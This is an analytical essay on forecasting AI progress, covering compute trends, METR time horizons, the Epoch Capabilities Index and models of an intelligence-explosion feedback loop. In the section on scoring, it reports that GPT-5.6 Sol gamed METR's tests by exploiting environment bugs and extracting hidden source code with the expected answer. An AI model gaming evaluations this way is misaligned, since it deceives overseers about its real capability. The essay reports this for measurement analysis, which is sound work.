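The leading labs' compute has grown partly because they have taken a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies used much of the rest for tasks such as recommending videos and advertisements.

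If two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and more than 80% in five. After that, they can't grow faster than the world's stock. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple compute each year would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. However, Epoch's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to stop compute growth soon.

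### A model of time horizons under a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. They start from two observations, that time horizons and R&D compute have both grown at constant rates, and add two equations. The first is the usual product form, with the time horizon Y as the measure of capability:

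Y = F(A × C)

where A is again algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. The second comes from the economics of innovation:

yearly growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

Here E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up as experimental compute grows, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

If experimental compute (E) grows at a steady rate, the growth of algorithms (A) settles at the rate that makes A^β grow as fast as E^λ, which is λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stops growing, A^β keeps rising, so algorithmic progress gradually fades.

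The final step assumes that training and experimental compute are fixed shares of total R&D compute, so that both grow at the same rate g. With all growth rates in logarithms,

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Since Y and compute have both grown steadily, γ must have been constant in the past. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

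Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. They also quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values and compute growing 4.2x a year, the time horizon doubles every 6.5 months, close to the seven months that METR measured. If compute grows about 2x a year, which is half as fast on a log scale, the doubling time becomes 13 months.

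The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, the date given by simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

More distant milestones suffer longer delays because more of the way to them lies in the slow period. If a milestone was still R years away on the old trend when growth slowed by a factor of r, the delay is

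delay = R × (r − 1)

If compute growth falls to a fifth of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away arrives four years late, and one that was two years away arrives eight years late. The seven-year result therefore depends heavily on which milestone is chosen and how far growth falls.

### Reservations about the model

Whitfill and colleagues say their scenario is primarily illustrative and that its assumption that only compute drives algorithmic progress is contestable. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms ever faster without needing more chips. When an appendix adds human researchers to the model, halving compute growth while staff keeps growing 1.6x a year cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Human labour therefore makes little difference, though AI labour could matter much more if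 it grew much faster.

A test of whether γ is constant used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which methods stay the same while compute varies. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models with too much or too little training data for their size. But the curve flattened slightly at the top, and allowing for this raised the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven. The test also can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, since the methods within each family didn't change.

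The assumption that training and experiments take fixed shares of compute is more doubtful than the paper suggests. The paper shows that the assumption does no harm if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, or if the experimental share is about λ/β times the training share, and it describes both conditions as plausible. But with λ/β at 0.95, the second condition requires a nearly even split, whereas Epoch's figures for OpenAI are closer to 10% for training and 90% for experiments. The first condition failed with GPT-5, at least for a while. If training compute doubles in a year while experimental compute quadruples, starting from a 10/90 split, the simplified formula overestimates the growth of time horizons by 28%. Such an error fades if the shares stabilize, but it can distort a forecast for the next few years.

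Becker has since become more doubtful that a slowdown will matter. In *Straight lines on graphs*, he writes that it may be too aggressive to assume that compute limits all algorithmic progress, and that AI labour could outweigh a compute slowdown. He now leans towards thinking that AI will reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown has much effect. In the delay formula, R would be zero for those milestones. He still holds that some past progress came from growing compute.

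### Trends that have always moved together

Plain extrapolation treats the growth of time horizons as a function of time alone, while Whitfill and colleagues treat it as a function of compute. Both fit the record equally well because compute has grown at a nearly constant rate. If compute doubles twice a year, every additional year brings two more doublings, so no statistical method can separate the effect of time from the effect of compute. The data determine the combined effect well (it is "stiff") but hardly constrain how much of it comes from each (the division is "sloppy"). More years of the same steady growth would make the estimate of the combined effect more precise but still leave the division unknown.

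The model families provide some outside evidence because they vary compute while holding methods fixed. Whitfill and colleagues used them to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year. If training compute grows 4.2x a year, it accounts for about 53% of the growth in the logarithm of effective compute, and algorithms account for the rest. The table shows what happens when compute growth halves, starting from a doubling time of seven months.

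| Assumption about the slowdown | New doubling time | Time from a one-hour to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons keep to their old trend | 7 months | 4.3 years |
| Training compute slows, algorithms keep improving as before | 9.5 months | 5.9 years |
| Algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute | 14 months | 8.6 years |

The first row holds only if something else speeds up enough to offset the loss, such as AI models doing more of the research. The second and third rows differ only in how much algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which can't be measured from the model families. The second row is also uncertain because the 95% range for algorithmic progress, about 2x to 37x a year, puts the doubling time anywhere from 8 to 11 months.

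Comparing labs with different rates of compute growth is a weak way to tell the two models apart, because labs learn from each other's methods, and one with slow compute growth can still benefit from experiments elsewhere. A better test would be for a lab to hold its experimental compute fixed in one area of research and track how quickly methods there improve. The two models give the same date if compute growth stays steady, but without such a test, a forecaster who expects a slowdown has to choose between them on grounds other than the past trend.

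## Capability as a single number

Capability has no natural unit, unlike compute, so anyone who measures it has to decide which tasks count and how to combine the results. An AI model that writes software well may still be bad at reading charts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both reduce such differences to one number per model, in different ways.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

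AI researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because AI models soon go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. In 2025, Ho and colleagues addressed this problem by linking benchmarks through the AI models that had been tested on several of them. Schools could use the same method to compare students who sat different exams, because the results of students who sat both would show which exam was harder.

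The method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The fit used no release dates or compute figures, so the steady rise in capability that they found isn't an assumption of the method.

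Adding the same amount to every model's capability C and every benchmark's difficulty D leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope α. The scale's zero point and unit are therefore arbitrary. Epoch AI's published index fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the index to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses the same equation but produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Each benchmark also has its own level of noise, which shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Epoch publishes the average of the plausible values and the range that contains the middle 90% of them.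 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no range because Epoch fixes their values, so every other model's range describes its position relative to those two.

Epoch illustrates the role of the slope with two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles).

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
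| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Steep benchmarks have more influence on the index. Suppose an AI model scores 72% on ARC-AGI, which suggests an ECI of 150, and 49% on WeirdML, which suggests 145. If the benchmarks are equally noisy, the best estimate from these two scores is about 149, because ARC-AGI is steeper. A score's influence is roughly proportional to α² × p(1 − p), where α is the benchmark's slope and p is the expected score. A benchmark therefore has about a thirteenth as much influence at an expected score of 98% as at 50%.

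Skills have no cost shares to serve as weights, so their weights in the index depend on which benchmarks exist and how steep and noisy those benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions stay the same. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that new data can also shift the scores of AI models that nobody has retested, because Epoch fits all the scores together.

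### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses its own tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of their times when they succeed. (Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.) Each AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits the curve

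chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a human needs, h is the AI model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of task length as difficulty. But METR sets the difficulty beforehand by timing people, while Epoch infers it from the scores of AI models. Timing people gives the horizon an understandable unit, but the method only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models.

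β averages roughly 0.6 on METR's tasks, according to the group's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that value, an AI model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed on 88% of one-hour tasks, 65% of five-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks.

Time horizons are averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt could therefore help on only about a third of these tasks.

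The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI model works on it. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals start without knowledge of the project, as a new employee would. If people familiar with the work needed half as long for every task, all the horizons would halve. That would delay the forecast date by one doubling time but leave the growth rate unchanged.

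### Why one number often works

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in their scores a single number can capture. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between AI models, called the first principal component, and then the best sum for whatever variation remains. If every pair of k benchmarks has a correlation of r, the first component explains

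(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation in standardised scores. For ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7, that is 73%, and each of the other nine components explains only 3%.

Ho and colleagues describe an analysis of this kind that Greg Burnham published with Epoch AI in 2025, using essentially the same data source as they did. Two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched the general capability that the index measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models.

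The one-number model's errors show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Even so, the one-number model explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The index also predicts time horizons fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the AI models that METR had measured and keeping the rest for checking. The index explained 85% of the variation in that logarithm, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data for the same comparison. If the horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical error is still about 1.2 doublings,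 or a factor of 2.2.

Benchmarks probably correlate partly because newer AI models are better at nearly everything. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 3 across AI models released over several years, and each skill adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. Any two skills then correlate at 0.9. Among AI models released at about the same time, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the correlation would fall to 0.2. An index can therefore track years of progress well without showing which current AI model is best for a particular job.

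A high correlation between skills in the past also doesn't guarantee that they will keep improving together. Forecasts of human-level AI have a further problem. Most people find abstract puzzles easier than graduate-level science questions, but many AI models have done better on the science questions, so no single scale can rank the difficulty of both tests correctly for both groups.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

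In 2025, METR used existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons for other kinds of tasks. The data were noisier than for its own tasks, and several benchmarks had only estimates of how long the tasks take people.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
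| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

A constant gap between domains is easy to correct for. METR puts computer use about two years behind the first group. If both keep growing at the same rate, a forecaster who has only the software trend can estimate dates for computer use by adding two years.

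Different growth rates cause much larger errors. If software horizons double every four months and another domain's horizons double every 20 months, their ratio grows more than fivefold each year. Five more doublings would take 1.7 years in software and 8.3 years in the other domain. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but that finding does little to reduce these errors if the exponential rates differ.

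The video benchmarks lack a meaningful horizon because longer videos aren't much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this slow decline puts its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, so METR suggests that the plain score may be more informative. Similarly, the price of a freelance programming job was a poor guide to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

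The comparison probably also favours work that AI does well. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, so developers can more easily train AI models on similar tasks. METR notes that the benchmark tasks cover few of the main skills in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

In November 2026, METR tried to cover work that is harder to check, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, AI models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

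Progress continued on the time horizon tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the best AI models had reached horizons of about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The evaluation-design test shows that AI models lag behind people at this kind of work, but a score of zero doesn't measure how far behind they are or how quickly they are catching up.

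### Higher reliability

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. On METR's curve, an AI model's 80% horizon is ln(4)/β doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings shorter, a factor of about 200. An AI model that succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about three minutes or less.

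If β stays the same for successive AI models, horizons at every reliability level grow at the same rate. With a doubling time of four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length nine months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it two and a half years after the 50% horizon. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. It expects the same at higher levels but hasn't measured those trends accurately, because that would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

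### When scoring changes the result

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a time horizon can depend on scoring rules. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public AI model it had tested with the same basic setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

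METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways. The last column below shows how long the trend would take to cover the differences, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range | Difference from the first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | None |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 11 months |
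| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 18 months |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set were 16 hours or longer to begin with, according to The Decoder. METR calls any horizon above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading AI models, based on its other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but a forecaster can't then use the result as independent evidence that the trend is continuing.

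Other measurement errors have been much smaller. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress. It changed earlier horizons less, so it also lowered the growth rate slightly. For AI models released over two years, if the latest model's horizon falls by 20% and the earliest model's stays the same, a doubling time of 4 months becomes 4.2 months.

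When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it found the same seven-month doubling time since 2019 as before, though it reused the old measurements for AI models from before 2023. One of the measure's main creators wrote for METR that month that he still believed the core results but that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### From an index to an event

Forecasters usually want to know when something will happen, such as AI taking over a company's programming. A smooth index gives them a date only if they know the index level at which that happens, and nobody does. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and converts it into expected benchmark scores, but knowing which scores would be enough to replace a programmer is just as hard.

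*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If some ECI score is enough for this work, it is probably higher than those two, but the test can't show how much higher.

A steep trend makes this less of a problem. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, misjudging the required level by 20 points, the whole distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, moves the date by only 1.4 years. The same reasoning applies to time horizons:

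| Doubling time | Required horizon wrong by 10x | Wrong by 50x | Wrong by 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 20 months | 5.5 years | 9.4 years | 16.6 years |

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event requires a horizon somewhere between a working week (40 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours), a 50-fold range. If the horizon doubles every four months, that range leaves less than two years of uncertainty about the date. Not knowing the exact horizon required is then a minor problem, provided that the trend continues until the event.

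As with compute requirements, not knowing the level matters more when growth is slow or likely to slow. Epoch finds that AI models without long reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, a 20-point error in the level moves the forecast date by 3.3 years.

The forecaster also has to choose which quantity to extend in a straight line. If horizons in three successive years are 1, 2 and 4 hours, a line through their logarithms gives 8 hours for the next year, while a line through the hours gives 5.3. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth. The ECI's scale depends on its S-shaped curve, so a different curve could make the same progress look less steady.

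The argument from a steep trend also fails if the event depends on a skill that improves more slowly than the index. Suppose a job requires a horizon of 160 hours in both coding and judgment. Coding starts at 40 hours, doubles every four months, and gets there in eight months. Judgment starts at one hour and needs 7.3 doublings, which would take 2.4 years at the same rate but 7.3 years if each doubling takes a year. METR similarly argues that the date when AI research is automated probably depends on the last skills that AI masters.

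Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is improving more slowly at real work than at benchmark tasks. He writes that the 80%-reliability horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If this continues, the unknown level will matter much more than the index's steep rise suggests. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, so the evidence for a lasting difference in growth rates is still weak.

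A forecaster can check for such a difference by testing successive AI models on work that closely resembles what the event requires. If their horizon on that work is a tenth as long as on METR's tasks but also doubles every four months, the event comes about 13 months later than METR's trend suggests. If the horizon on that work doubles every eight months instead, the delay is longer and increases with the horizon the event requires.

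## Feedback and bottlenecks

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and judge ideas for the next generation of models. Past trends reflect little of this help. If the help grows, each year's progress raises the next year's growth rate, so a mistake in estimating the strength of this feedback compounds. Leaving it out can change whether a forecast shows progress slowing or accelerating, while leaving out other details usually shifts the forecast date by months or years.

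### The loop and its condition

Cunningham and colleagues describe the feedback as a loop with three links. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort (the combined total of human researchers, experiments and AI research), and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity:

- c is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.
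- b is the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1%.
- a is the percentage rise in the flow of new improvements when research effort rises by 1%.

A fourth elasticity, the self-spillover s, represents the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. If s is 1, a fixed research effort improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. In most industries s is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find.

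A 1% gain in efficiency therefore raises the flow of improvements by s% directly and by a × b × c% through the loop. The total elasticity is s + a × b × c. Growth speeds up if this total exceeds 1, which for s below 1 is the same as

(a × b × c) / (1 − s) > 1

The condition assumes that human labour, compute and all other outside inputs stay fixed. If the value is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, and progress gradually stops. At 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and above 1 it accelerates in a self-sustaining way.

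Even fully automated research slows down if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. A machine better than people at designing machines therefore might not set off an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

### Two estimates on either side of a threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have usable estimates for everything except b. The return to research, a / (1 − s), is about 1 if algorithms and research effort both grow 3x a year. They use 6.5 for c, so ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points to the ECI. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so each point is an equal proportional step. The loop then sustains itself if b is above 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

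To estimate how large b has been, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly found that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have more recently reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts b at 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that b is rising.

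The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which published estimates go up to 10x a year. Cunningham and colleagues don't rerun their calculation with that figure, but under their formula the return to research would become ln(10) / ln(3), or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The same 9% would then exceed the threshold, reversing the conclusion. The conclusion reverses at any rate above about 7x a year.

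Faster growth in research effort has the opposite effect, because it means each improvement took more work. If effort grew 3.7x a year instead of 3x, the threshold would return to about 9%.

| Algorithmic progress | Growth of research effort | ECI points from ten times the compute | Required gain per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 3x a year | 15 | 15% | No |
| 10x a year | 3x a year | 15 | 7% | Yes |
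| 10x a year | 5x a year | 15 | 11% | No |
| 10x a year | 3x a year | 8.6 | 13% | No |

The last row corrects an inconsistency in the second. If training compute grows 4.2x a year and algorithms improve 10x, effective compute grows 42x. At 15 points for each tenfold increase, the ECI would rise by 24 points a year, but Epoch AI has measured about 14. The original inputs give 16.5, much closer to the measured rise. A forecaster who assumes faster algorithmic progress must therefore also assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds fewer points. Lowering that number to 8.6 makes the 10x rate match the measured rise, and it reverses the verdict again.

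The second row is therefore weak evidence that the loop already sustains itself. It mainly shows that a forecaster can change the answer by updating one input and keeping another that no longer fits. The answer depends just as much on the survey figure. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, which come to only 2% to 4% per point and fall short in every row.

### Small errors near the threshold

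With outside inputs fixed, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to A^(E − 1), where A is the efficiency and E is the total elasticity. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate halves if E is 0.9, since 1,000^(−0.1) is 0.5, and doubles if E is 1.1. If efficiency starts out growing 3x a year, it ends up growing 1.7x a year in the first case and 9x in the second.

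| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years if E is 0.9 | Years if E is 1.0 | Years if E is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000x | 9.1 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000x | 27.1 | 12.6 | 6.8 |

Over the first tenfold gain, the three paths differ by half a year, which is well within the uncertainty about past progress, so they are hard to tell apart at first. By the time efficiency has grown a millionfold, they differ by twenty years. A plain trend, shown in the middle column, is therefore a good guide to the near future even if E is a little off, but a poor guide to the distant future.

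If E stays at 1.1, the equation makes efficiency infinite after 9.1 years. Modellers don't take this literally, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the infinity comes from assuming that the speed of improvement is a power of A, not from accelerating growth in general. If the speed is proportional to A × log(A) instead, efficiency eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

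Ord also points to an omitted detail, the generation time, or how long one trip around the loop takes. Growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit in a model where improvements feed back into research only after a delay. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result the recursive reproduction number. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if this number exceeds 1. If it is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can't grow more than 1.44-fold a year, however many researchers work on it.

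Most coarse models treat the feedback as immediate, which causes little error while the growth rate takes years to double. But on the path with an E of 1.1, the growth rate always doubles in half the time left before the infinite point. About a year before that point, it would have to double within a single six-month cycle, so the equation is no longer believable.

### More researchers without more experiments

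The elasticities can also change as the feedback loop runs. If AI supplies far more research labour while the compute for experiments stays fixed, adding more labour may stop helping. How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which labs raise compute per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if this elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

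Suppose the two inputs start with equal weight and research labour grows a thousandfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Then they checked how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

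In the first specification, research output depends on labour and the raw amount of research compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, so they are strong substitutes. In the second, output depends on labour and the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

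The same history supports both results because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Labs bought much more compute per employee as it got cheaper, which looks like substitution. But frontier models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and labs didn't replace experiments with staff as much as they would have if the two were substitutes.

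The data don't show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's 90/10 split for OpenAI in the same year implies that research compute was nine times training compute. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but the ratio has probably changed over time.

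Whether acceleration is plausible depends on which specification is used. If labour and compute are substitutes, the feedback loop can accelerate progress as long as returns to research are high enough. If they are complements and compute is fixed, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, since human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion without AI's help.

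In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence for a compute bottleneck as mixed. Small experiments can mislead, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and AI researchers might learn to do it better.

A shortage of training compute could break the feedback loop at another point, because some algorithmic gains depend on scale. In an extreme case considered by Cunningham and colleagues, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could make algorithms a thousand times better without making any model more capable. But labs may have favoured methods that work best at large scale because they expected their compute to grow. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

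### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Growth spurts stall because AI improves only some of the algorithms that a system needs. For a system with two algorithms, let h be the share of compute that goes to the one AI is improving. Overall efficiency accelerates only if

s + a × b × c × h − (1 − h) > 1

The share h weakens the loop because only part of each gain reaches the whole system. The last term accounts for that part shrinking further as the algorithm improves.

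In an invented case, the self-spillover is 0.5 and the loop product is 2.4. If both algorithms use half the compute, the left side is 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.2, so progress accelerates. Once AI has made one algorithm three times as efficient, that algorithm uses only a quarter of the compute. The left side is then 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.75 = 0.35, and progress slows sharply, though the whole system is only 1.5 times as efficient as it was at the start. A forecaster who measured the loop during the acceleration and assumed it would stay as strong would be badly wrong.

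Natural limits have a similar effect. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip achieves 50% of the possible speed, AI can at most double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while additional human labour kept producing improvements. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence that AI uses up the easy improvements quickly.

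Even a lasting acceleration in algorithmic progress might not improve the abilities being forecast. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop. AI systems can practise optimising code against a quick automatic test, but many other jobs offer slow or unclear feedback and may require data that is hard to collect.

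Suppose the total elasticity for algorithms is 1.1, but each 1% gain in efficiency also weakens the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.2%. The relevant figure for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. AI research would speed up while progress on most other work slowed down. An index made up mostly of coding and mathematics tests would follow the trend in AI research, but a forecast of AI's effect on the economy needs the trend in other work. This gap may not last, because an AI system that is good only at research could still discover a method that lets models learn all kinds of work from less data.

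### Better AI researchers and more of them

Coarse models often measure AI research labour as an equivalent number of human researchers. This implies that enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one, and that enough first-year students could replace a leading scientist. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces this single number with capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work each unit of compute does on those tasks.

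In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI capability and efficiency to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of progress. Improving capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed amount of AI labour then has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and another for capability, and each has to exceed 1. Efficiency has grown about 2.5x a year and research staff about 2.4x, which gives a return of 1.07. He derives capability from METR's time horizons and task lengths, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. Excluding the horizon growth that came from more compute, the return for capability is 3.45.

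He then drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws and both conditions held in 49%, so adding the second condition made little difference. The rate of efficiency progress mattered far more. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced an acceleration, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

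Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability, partly because he chose the ranges himself. The model also leaves out limits on training and experimental compute. Given these caveats, splitting a total made less difference here than an uncertain number that was already in the coarser model.

### How Davidson's model handles automation

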